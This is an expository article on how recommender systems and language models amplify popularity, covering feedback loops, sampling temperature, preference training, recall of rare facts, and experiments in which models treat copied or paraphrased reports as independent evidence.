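Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, can create a feedback loop automatically. When a viewer watches a suggested film, the system records this as evidence of her taste. After it is retrained, it uses that record to choose new suggestions for her and for people like her. But she may have watched the film only because it was at the top of the list. A system that does not account for this learns partly from its own earlier suggestions, a problem known as algorithmic confounding.

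Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the problem with communities of 100 users, adding ten new items in every round. Each user multiplied the value she expected from each item by a factor that shrank with its position in the list, then chose the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen over it. They compared several recommendation methods with random suggestions and with an ideal system that knew every user's true preferences. They either trained each method once or retrained it every round.

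Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without a matching gain in how much users benefited from them. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like other people's. The feedback loop also changed how consumption was spread across items, and two methods could make users' behaviour equally alike while concentrating consumption to different degrees.

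In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They ran three recommendation methods for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to the data after each round. With all three methods, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings. Women's recorded tastes moved towards those of the whole population and changed more than men's did.

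Part of this result follows from the simulation's design. The simulated viewers choose a film by its position in the list, regardless of their opinion of it, and never hear about films from friends. In their mathematical argument, Mansoury and colleagues assume that recommended films are more popular than the films already in the data. Adding them must therefore raise the data's average popularity, so the next round starts from a higher level. The simulation is more useful for comparing methods and groups of users than for testing whether popularity rises at all.

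The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) also relies on simulated results to describe how feedback makes popular items more popular. In a simulation, researchers, unlike real shops, know every user's true preferences and can rerun the same market with one rule changed. Simulations can show that a mechanism can cause concentration by itself, but not how much of the concentration in a real market it causes, since real people ignore suggestions, read reviews and talk to one another. In the search dispute, for example, letting queries vary was enough to overturn the main prediction.

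### More variety for each shopper, less for the market

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomized experiment on the website of a large North American retailer, covering 82,290 products and more than 1.1 million users. Some shoppers saw recommendations of the "customers who bought this also bought" type and others saw none. The recommendations made sales less diverse across the whole shop, and the effect was larger when they were based on what people had bought than on what they had viewed.

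The variety each shopper bought did not always fall and could even rise. For example, suppose four readers each buy two obscure books, all different, so that the shop sells eight titles once each. A recommender then leads each reader to buy a different obscure book and the same two bestsellers instead. Each reader has three books rather than two, but the shop sells only six titles, and the two bestsellers account for eight of its twelve sales. In Lee and Hosanagar's purchase records, recommendations similarly helped people explore new products but often led different people to the same ones.

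Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular products rose more, so niche products lost market share. Recommendations could therefore bring a small shoemaker new customers while also concentrating the market.

The term "popularity bias" covers several of these effects. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*: how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly recommendations are spread across the catalogue, and how far they depart from a particular user's taste for popular or niche items. If a listener's past songs averaged 1,000 plays and the recommended songs average 1,500, the departure is 50%. Recommending hits to someone who already listens to hits doesn't depart from their taste, but it still adds to market concentration. Likewise, a shopping assistant could give every user a suitable answer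 and still leave a few brands with most of the sales.

### When following popularity improves quality

Popularity can also help people find good things. Music Lab's first visitors had 48 unfamiliar songs to choose from and no guidance, so many never heard the best ones. Van de Rijt suggests that later visitors used the download counts to decide what to try, then downloaded what they liked. This is one reason the match between popularity and quality improved during the experiment.

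In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), Nematzadeh and colleagues looked for the conditions under which choosing what is popular brings good items to the top. They simulated a market in which each item has a fixed quality and a single parameter sets how much effort exploring takes. Choosing what is popular helped good items when exploring took moderate effort, and was more likely to do harm outside that range. When exploring is easy, people can find good items for themselves and gain little from a ranking. When it is very hard, almost everyone relies on the ranking, which mostly keeps items on top because they were lucky early on. When it takes moderate effort, enough people test items for themselves to make the ranking informative, and others benefit from what they find.

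*The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (2018) reports a similar limit in another model. Ranking by popularity helped people discover good content, but when exploring took a lot of effort, even a random ranking made popularity match quality more closely than ranking by popularity did.

Such rankings handle new items especially poorly, because a page that few people have visited may be obscure for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, by Pandey, Roy and colleagues, therefore proposes making search rankings partly random, so that some unknown pages get a chance to be seen. This does not reliably solve the problem either, since in the 2018 model random promotion sometimes barely changed how well popularity matched quality, and sometimes made the match worse.

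### Which parts of the loop a language model shares

Like a recommender system, a language model that recommends shoes shortens a long list of options to a few, gives the first name a prominent place, and can influence what people buy. But those purchases usually have a weaker effect on later recommendations. An online shop records every purchase and can use it in the next round of training. A purchase that follows a chatbot's advice normally affects later answers only if someone writes about the shoe on the web, and many buyers never do. Text written by models can also affect later answers through the web.

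Visitors to Music Lab could see the download counts and ignore them, but someone reading a language model's answer may not know that popularity influenced it.

However, people can tell a chatbot much more than they usually type into a search box. A request that mentions wide feet, a sore Achilles tendon and a budget of 100 euros narrows the choice of shoes more than "best running shoe" does. If the chatbot uses those details, its recommendations could spread across many brands, much as varied queries spread traffic across websites.

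## What models learn from how often something is mentioned

Famous brands appear often in a language model's training text. As a result, the model may answer more questions about them correctly, repeat what most pages claim about them, or rate them above their rivals. These effects need separate evidence, because a model can recall a lot about a brand and still rate it badly.

### How frequency becomes probability

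During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. It then incurs a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. Suppose the words "the best running shoe is" occur many times in the training text, with A next in 60% of cases and B in the other 40%. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average penalty is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

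The penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when q = 0.6. It rises to 0.693 if the model gives both shoes the same probability, and to 0.984 if it gives A a probability of 90%. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce A's lead (an amplification exponent g of 1) rather than exaggerate it.

This calculation assumes that the same words recur many times. Most sentences on the web are rare or unique, so a model has to generalize from similar ones. An answer about shoes for wide feet may draw on the many pages about running shoes in general, which mostly name famous brands. Generalization could amplify what is already popular when a model answers niche questions, even though the training rule itself favours reproducing the frequencies in the training data.

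The penalties also add up over passages, and a copy counts the same as an independent source. Correlation neglect is therefore built into next-word training.

Developers usually then fine-tune the model on example answers, with the same kind of penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this can leave a model's answers less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

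### Likeliest answers and low temperatures

A trained model supplies probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick the words. If the software draws at random according to the probabilities, A gets 60% of the recommendations. If it always picks the most likely word, A gets all of them.

A setting called temperature covers the range in between. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The amplification exponent for a choice between single words is therefore 1/T. A temperature of 0.7 gives an exponent of about 1.43, which turns 60/40 into 64/36. In the invented market where one brand has 20% of the mentions and eighty others have 1% each, the same temperature raises the leader's share to 47%. Temperatures above 1 make the shares more equal.

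Many brand names consist of several word fragments, which the software picks one at a time, so 1/T is only approximate for whole names.

### Preference training

In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this raises the exponent above 1 because raters like typical text. By typical they mean text that the model already considered probable before preference training. They write the reward for an answer y as

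reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y),

where p(y) is the answer's probability before preference training and α measures the raters' taste for typical text. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. The known solution to this problem is

new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y)/β).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β).

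For two equally good answers, the quality factor cancels and the exponent is 1 + α/β, which is above 1 if raters prefer typical text at all. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. When one answer is better, the quality factor can offset the other answer's higher starting probability.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public dataset. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. In four preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance.

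These values of α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log probability per word fragment, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n fragments, the matching exponent is 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that is 6.7 for an answer of one fragment but only 1.06 for an answer of a hundred. The predicted effect on a brand name inside a long answer could therefore be small. The pairs were also matched on correctness but not on clarity, so α may partly reflect a preference for clear prose, which may itself be more probable. And raters who prefer familiar phrasing may not prefer familiar shoe brands.

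Models' output becomes less varied as training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% before any fine-tuning, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. Most of the drop came before preference training, so a bias toward typical text in the preference data can't be the main cause.

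In another test, more closely related to popularity, they asked models to name a US state 500 times and compared the answers with how often each state's name appears in a public collection of about 900 million web documents. The models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. But when asked to list the possible answers with a probability for each, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to the web frequencies. Apparently the model had retained the frequencies, but its usual way of answering, naming one state at a time, exaggerated the differences between them.

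Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities as a remedy. In 40 similar questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, 100 direct replies covered 10% of the correct answers on average. Asking for 20 answers at a time covered 64%, and asking for probabilities as well raised that to 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that asking for probabilities works about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Someone choosing a shoe could probably get most of the benefit by asking for a long list.

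When a model keeps giving the same few answers, they aren't always the popular ones. According to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered 4 when asked to roll a die. Neither answer is an obvious favourite of web writers, so finding little variety in a model's answers isn't enough to show that it favours what is popular.

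### Amplification inside an attention head

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) derives popularity amplification from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier item in the input influences the next prediction. The paper analyses a recommender that predicts a user's next click or purchase from the sequence of past ones.

A single attention head gives each past item a score z and a weight proportional to e^z, with the weights adding up to one. If all scores are equal, a brand that makes up 60% of the history gets 60% of the weight. But early in training, frequent items receive stronger updates, which can raise their scores. Raising one item's score by s relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their weights by e^s, so a difference of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 71/29.

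Han and colleagues prove a lower bound on this amplification under several assumptions. The crucial one is that later training does not fully undo the early advantage. They also consider one head in isolation and replace the recommender's usual training penalty with a simpler one.

Chat models use the same attention formula, so the mechanism could operate in them. However, the theorem concerns items that are frequent in both the input and the training data, and a chat model can name a brand that isn't in the prompt. Chat models also have many other components, and their training penalizes exaggerated probabilities in the final output. The derivation therefore shows how amplification could start inside a chat model, but not that the model's answers amplify popularity.

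A separate experiment suggests that early effects of frequency can fade. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and repeatedly asked them which of two countries was larger. France had about three times as many mentions as Brazil in the text collection they used, although Brazil is 15 times as large. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country with more mentions. This effect peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000, when many models favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. The models learned to compare areas only if at least 0.1% of their training text consisted of such comparisons.

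When Chan and colleagues evened out the number of mentions, the models' early preference for frequent names became much weaker, so unequal counts had caused at least part of it. But the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions. Larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and trained only on ordinary text, went through the same phases in the same order, though not every phase appeared in every task. Chan and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their attention scores, so they did not directly test Han and colleagues' assumption.

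### Knowing rare facts

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when their training data contained more relevant documents. The same year, Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the popularity of the person or thing the question was about. Later models get far more rare facts right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that larger models correctly recall less-cited scientific papers, while their gains on common topics level off.

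The remaining problem is often that models can't recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it continue. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first concert there.

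GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. The best models' storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The storage test was more lenient than the recall test, which explains part of the overall gap between storage and recall, but both tests treated popular and rare facts alike. Even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, so these results may be too optimistic for a six-person shoe workshop with no article.

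A model won't necessarily know a fact just because it has seen it often. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with a billion parameters during training and found that it learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

A model can also give one version of a story and omit another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which accounts differ. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97% of the questions. But open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account for only about 5% of the questions, and the best with more than a trillion did so for 52%.

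### Famous wrong answers and repeated false claims

Models can also make more mistakes when the wrong options are famous. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with different wrong options and measured fame by Wikipedia page visits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.1% of one set of 874 questions correctly when the wrong options were selected at random. This fell to 58.7% when all the wrong options were more famous than the right one, and rose to 67.3% when all were less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. Several smaller models did no worse with famous wrong options, perhaps because some of these were easy to rule out.

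The paper also reports a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and the fame of the chosen option. That figure is weak evidence about the models, because every wrong option in that version was more famous than the right one, so even a random mistake counted as choosing a more famous option.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repetition can replace a model's correct belief. They define a belief as a model's preference for one of two competing answers. They continued training Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts. Some of the text was true, and some made false claims, such as that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. Each claim appeared in many wordings, from forum posts to academic prose.

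| False share of the new training text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, another 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. Excluding those, roughly 7–14% of the answers were false when a tenth of the new text was false, and 36–51% were false when half of it was. The share of false answers was therefore close to or below the share of false text in the new material. But the models had also learned the true versions in their original training, so recent repetition had a large effect relative to the much smaller share of false claims in all the text they had been trained on.

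A model's preference often stayed the same for long stretches and then changed abruptly. Churina and colleagues also found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialized ones, so wide coverage in earlier training text did not protect a fact from change. The experiment was much harsher than an ordinary update because the new text contained only these 52 items. It shows that repetition can overturn what a small model has learned, but not how many repetitions that would take among trillions of words on other subjects.

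### What removing duplicates can fix

Developers commonly delete duplicates from training text. Exact matching finds identical passages, and looser methods also find passages that share most of their wording. If 500 websites publish the same press release unchanged, either method can reduce it to one copy, so the model trains on one copy instead of 500.

Neither method reliably detects a reworded claim. Exact matching would miss most of the false claims in the Qwen experiment, and it would also miss fifty articles that each paraphrase one magazine's test.

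*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counted exact copies of sentences from well-known novels in two public training collections. The count missed copies that differed only by a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. A 140-word paragraph typically had no exact match, although both collections contained many copies of the books.

Nik Khah also tested how much extra copies matter, using 747 sentences from the middle of six novels and pairs of models trained on the two collections. If extra copies make a sentence easier to predict, each model should do relatively better on the sentences that appear more often in its own collection. The effect was barely detectable, with a rank correlation of −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. A strong effect appeared only above about a thousand copies, but those sentences were famous lines, so the test could not separate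 the effect of copying from that of fame.

These results are about exact wording rather than facts or brands. They suggest that removing duplicates matters most for text that has been copied very many times. But a famous shoe brand mostly appears in thousands of differently worded reviews, adverts and forum posts, which a duplicate filter would leave in place.

### Rating something highly

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) is the closest study to a direct test of ratings, though it tests judgments of popularity instead. The researchers counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the complete training text of OLMo, an open model. They then asked OLMo which of two items was more popular, and used its answers to rank them.

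The larger of two versions produced a ranking that had an average correlation of 0.80 with the mention counts, where 1 means the same order. For products alone, the correlation was 0.72. These figures are high partly because the sample combined the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned items of each type. Within those two groups of products, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.48.

The model can thus estimate fairly well how often its training text mentions something. This result doesn't show popularity bias, because mention frequency is the right basis for answering a question about popularity, and Mozafari and colleagues never asked which item was better.

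No study yet seems to have tested this directly by comparing mention counts in an open training collection with a model's ratings of quality. Researchers could ask a model to rate a few hundred running shoes without searching the web, then compare the ratings with both the number of mentions and the results of independent laboratory tests. If shoes with equal test results received higher ratings when they had more mentions, that would suggest popularity bias. The researchers would also have to separate praise from complaints, because a poorly made shoe can be mentioned often too.

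## Experiments with repeated and copied documents

Researchers can rarely change a model's training text, but they can easily change the documents in its prompt. They can give a model one report, add a copy, and measure how much the answer changes. A copy adds no evidence, so a model that can identify it as a copy should give the same answer. These experiments resemble an AI search engine, which also generates its answer from a handful of documents.

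### Two copies against a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of small tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. Each table named its source, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The people, products and places were fictional, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave each answer, and showed every pair in both orders because a table's position can also affect the choice.

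When one table came from a government agency and one from a social media user, most models favoured the agency. Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 percentage points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 percentage points |
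| One table that names two users | 6.2 percentage points |

The models responded mainly to the number of tables that gave an answer, rather than the number of sources behind it. All 13 moved towards the repeated answer, and the effect was even larger when neither side named a source. Someone who counted sources would give two users the same weight whether their answer filled one table or two, and would ignore a user's second post.

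The attention mechanism may explain some of this, since two tables out of three with equal scores get two thirds of the weight. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the words the same and changed only how they were divided into records. They gave four small open models four 40-word passages from one document, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the passages raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. When the passages came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

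The models apparently treated each record as a separate source. Search software often splits long pages into passages before placing them in a prompt, so a page split into four passages could have more influence than an equally good page left whole.

Schuster and colleagues told the models in the prompt to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models didn't return to their original preferences.

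Fine-tuning worked better in the one model tested, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The training used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. It pushed the model to give the same probabilities for the repeated version as the original model had given without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repeating a social media post set against a government source from 33.2 to 7.2 percentage points. The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to types of source not seen in training.

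However, the extra tables in training were always exact copies, and Schuster and colleagues did not test paraphrases. The training also included no matching answers from people who had checked the fact independently, so a model trained this way might learn to discount real agreement too.

### Paraphrases against separate pages

Web pages often repeat a claim in different words. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 of these questions, Naphade recorded a model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten documents that argued for the opposite answer. These were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

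| Model | Different pages | Paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different pages did in every model, but they needed more documents. When an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases or 1.3 to 1.5 different pages. Llama changed its answer more often after one or two different pages than after the same number of paraphrases. Paraphrases overtook different pages only as the number of documents grew.

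The different pages already have this advantage with one document, when nothing is repeated, so the two sets of texts must differ in some way other than repetition. Their quality could also affect the later results. An AI model rated three quarters of the collected pages as weak evidence, and ten clear paraphrases might persuade better than ten pages of uneven quality. Naphade also didn't trace where the different pages got their information, so some may have shared a source. The gaps of 6 to 12 percentage points are therefore only a rough measure of how strongly the models favour repetition. Still, none of the four models found different pages clearly more convincing, as a reader who valued independent sources should have.

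The effect was weaker when the prompt began with one document for each answer, and the models needed more documents to change their answers. In this setup, Llama responded more to different pages than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. An AI search engine could use this result by searching for pages that disagree.

Asking the model to explain itself was less useful. Llama correctly identified the document that most influenced its answer for only 26% of questions. Asking models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average, but the request came only after they had answered, so their reasoning may only have justified that answer.

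Repetition doesn't always help a claim. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Ross and colleagues (2026) in which models answered questions about fictional facts without any attempt to mislead them. Copies and paraphrases hardly improved accuracy, while more varied documents improved it a lot. A likely reason is that the model only had to find and understand the answer, and a second copy adds nothing new. When documents conflict, the model has to choose between claims, and repetition can influence that choice.

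### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in a sample of 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Their software divided the opening of each article into overlapping sequences of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if roughly 60% or more of their combined sequences appeared in both.

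By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Most copied stories appeared at just two of the sampled outlets, but 165 appeared at 11 to 50.

Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs. News agencies had supplied 52 of them, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, and only eight reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches that shared standard text such as login notices. When the researchers removed this text before comparing the articles, most false matches disappeared, but the share of articles with a near-copy stayed at 18.9%.

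### Three reprints of one report

Metales and colleagues tested how models respond to such copies. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed four models reports of each claim from invented news outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | phi4 (14 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
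|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, all from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten copies, from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a table listing the same original source | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

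The models' mistake is that they accept a claim much more often when given two more copies of the same news report. Acceptance rose from 6% to 71% in Llama and from 21% to 90% in phi4. Believing a single report that nothing contradicts is not clearly a mistake. These figures also don't measure how well the models distinguish truth from falsehood, because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

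Copies also made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to accept a claim, though reports in different words had a larger effect. Without the option to answer "Unsure", Pro seemed less affected, as its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. When it could answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three reports in different words. Different wording is a weak sign of separate reporting, because a language model can rewrite an article in seconds.

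None of the models showed a simple relationship between the number of copies and how often it accepted a claim. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies exceeded the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only to 61%.

The choice of task also matters. Both this experiment and the one with conflicting tables included Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. When the model had to choose between two answers, it favoured the one that a single social media user repeated, but when it had to decide whether an isolated claim was true, it accepted no claims after three copies from a single news outlet. A model's sensitivity to copies in one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its sensitivity in another.

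The note about reprints barely affected Llama or phi4, but it reduced Pro's acceptance to zero. That is too low, because three reprints of a story should be about as convincing as one report, and Pro accepted 64% of claims after a single report without a note. Pro also rejected every true claim about an invented person when the note was present. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story.

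A mistaken note can therefore do harm. When Metales and colleagues labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Acceptance would presumably also fall if true news that three reporters had confirmed separately were labelled this way. Falsely stating that copies were independent did less harm here, since it did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. A plain table of original sources affected Llama and Flash more than the explicit note did, but neither had much effect on phi4.

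### Recognizing a shared origin without using it

A model might count copies as separate evidence because it doesn't detect their shared origin, or because it detects it but doesn't use that information when it answers. Medical research is a good place to test this, since one clinical trial often leads to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim about a treatment, evidence from an initial trial, and a further paper.

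One case concerned erenumab, a drug for preventing migraines. The initial evidence came from a trial called STRIVE. One later paper analyzed STRIVE further, and another reported a separate trial called ARISE. When Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which paper came from an independent study, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when they asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same thing happened with treatments for asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake with exact repeats of a paper.

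For two other treatments, an instruction to group papers by trial, together with labels identifying each trial, reduced this mistake from four attempts in five to none. GPT-5.5 still gave credit to independent trials. Two small models, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, still made the mistake in every attempt. These cases show that a model can reliably identify a shared origin and still ignore it. There are too few of them to establish how often the mistake occurs in general, and repeated attempts at the same case don't add new ones.

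Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found similar gaps across 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two observers disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, separately, which one it believed. They also swapped the two records to see whether the model would believe the other observer instead. Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters identified the better observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no overall effect on whom it believed. GPT-6 Sol identified the better observer every time and always switched whom it believed when the records were swapped.

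In a more direct test of copying, repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same observation changed them by 5.7 points. Replacing that shared observation with a separate one changed them by 58.7 points. A careful reader would respond in roughly the same way, whereas phi4 responded very differently to news reprints. The task is probably much easier than recognizing a copied article, because the scenarios state which original observation each messenger is passing on.

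Models weren't always consistent across tests. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in the messenger test, but by only 0.7 points in another test that also varied the observers' records and the quality of their evidence. Neither number measures how well the model did, because these scenarios have no single right answer.

Zhang and colleagues got some models to use information they had previously ignored. When they restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect on Qwen3.5 of swapping the observers' records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 percentage points. It reached 64.4 points when they also organized the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing them. In the 9-billion-parameter version, the same rule hardly changed how the model used the observers' records, but it raised the effect of independent evidence from 36.2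 to 58.2 points. A prompt that sets out the facts and explains how to weigh them may therefore help more than a general warning about repetition, although the two were tested on different models.

The gap between checking information and using it also appears when models are given proposed answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models answers from outside, such as a calculator result of 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). In logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. The models checked and answered in separate conversations, as in Krishna and colleagues' study, so they couldn't see their own verdicts when they answered. A system might do better if it first asked the model where each report came from and then included its answers in the prompt,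 but neither paper reports testing this.

Kawada and Kellis also found that a proposed answer was more persuasive if the model already assigned it a high probability. A misconception that is common on the web could therefore be reinforced twice, first by training, which makes it more probable, and then by retrieval, which supplies pages that repeat it.

### When the model knows how the reports are related

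The best models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt contains everything they need. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer. Two sources each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how likely each answer was before any reports arrived, which reports shared a source, and how strongly their errors were correlated. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probability for every problem.

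Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of it in all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. In another test, both models treated a paraphrase as a copy and gave the right amount of extra weight to a new report from the same source.

Two cheaper models from the same companies did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement within a source. When a source's reports all had the same error, three of them should have counted as exactly one report, but Haiku weighted them as about 2.9. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

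The task is closer to a probability problem than to a web search, since web pages don't state how their errors correlate with those of other pages. But the results do show that language models can discount copies.

### Why counting each source once can make answers worse

A common remedy is to tell a model to count each source only once, but this discards any evidence that the source's other reports add. Suppose three testers at one magazine each try shoes A and B, and all prefer A. Each tester is right 65% of the time, and before the test the two shoes were equally likely to be better. The table shows how likely A is to be better, using the weights Shao and colleagues calculated for three agreeing reports from one source.

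| Correlation of the testers' errors | Correct probability | Counting the magazine once | Counting three independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 65% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 65% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 65% | 86% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 86% |

Counting the magazine once is right if two of the testers copied the third, but it discards two good tests if they worked separately and make unrelated mistakes.

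Shao and colleagues tested this remedy by instructing models to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. When the reports erred independently, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which raised their error from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points on every problem.

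The instruction raised Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports' errors were independent, but reduced it by 0.030 when they were fully dependent, because it corrected Haiku's tendency to overcount. Luna's error fell by 0.014 with independent reports, even though Luna rarely followed the instruction. A developer therefore can't judge the instruction's effect on error by checking whether a model follows it.

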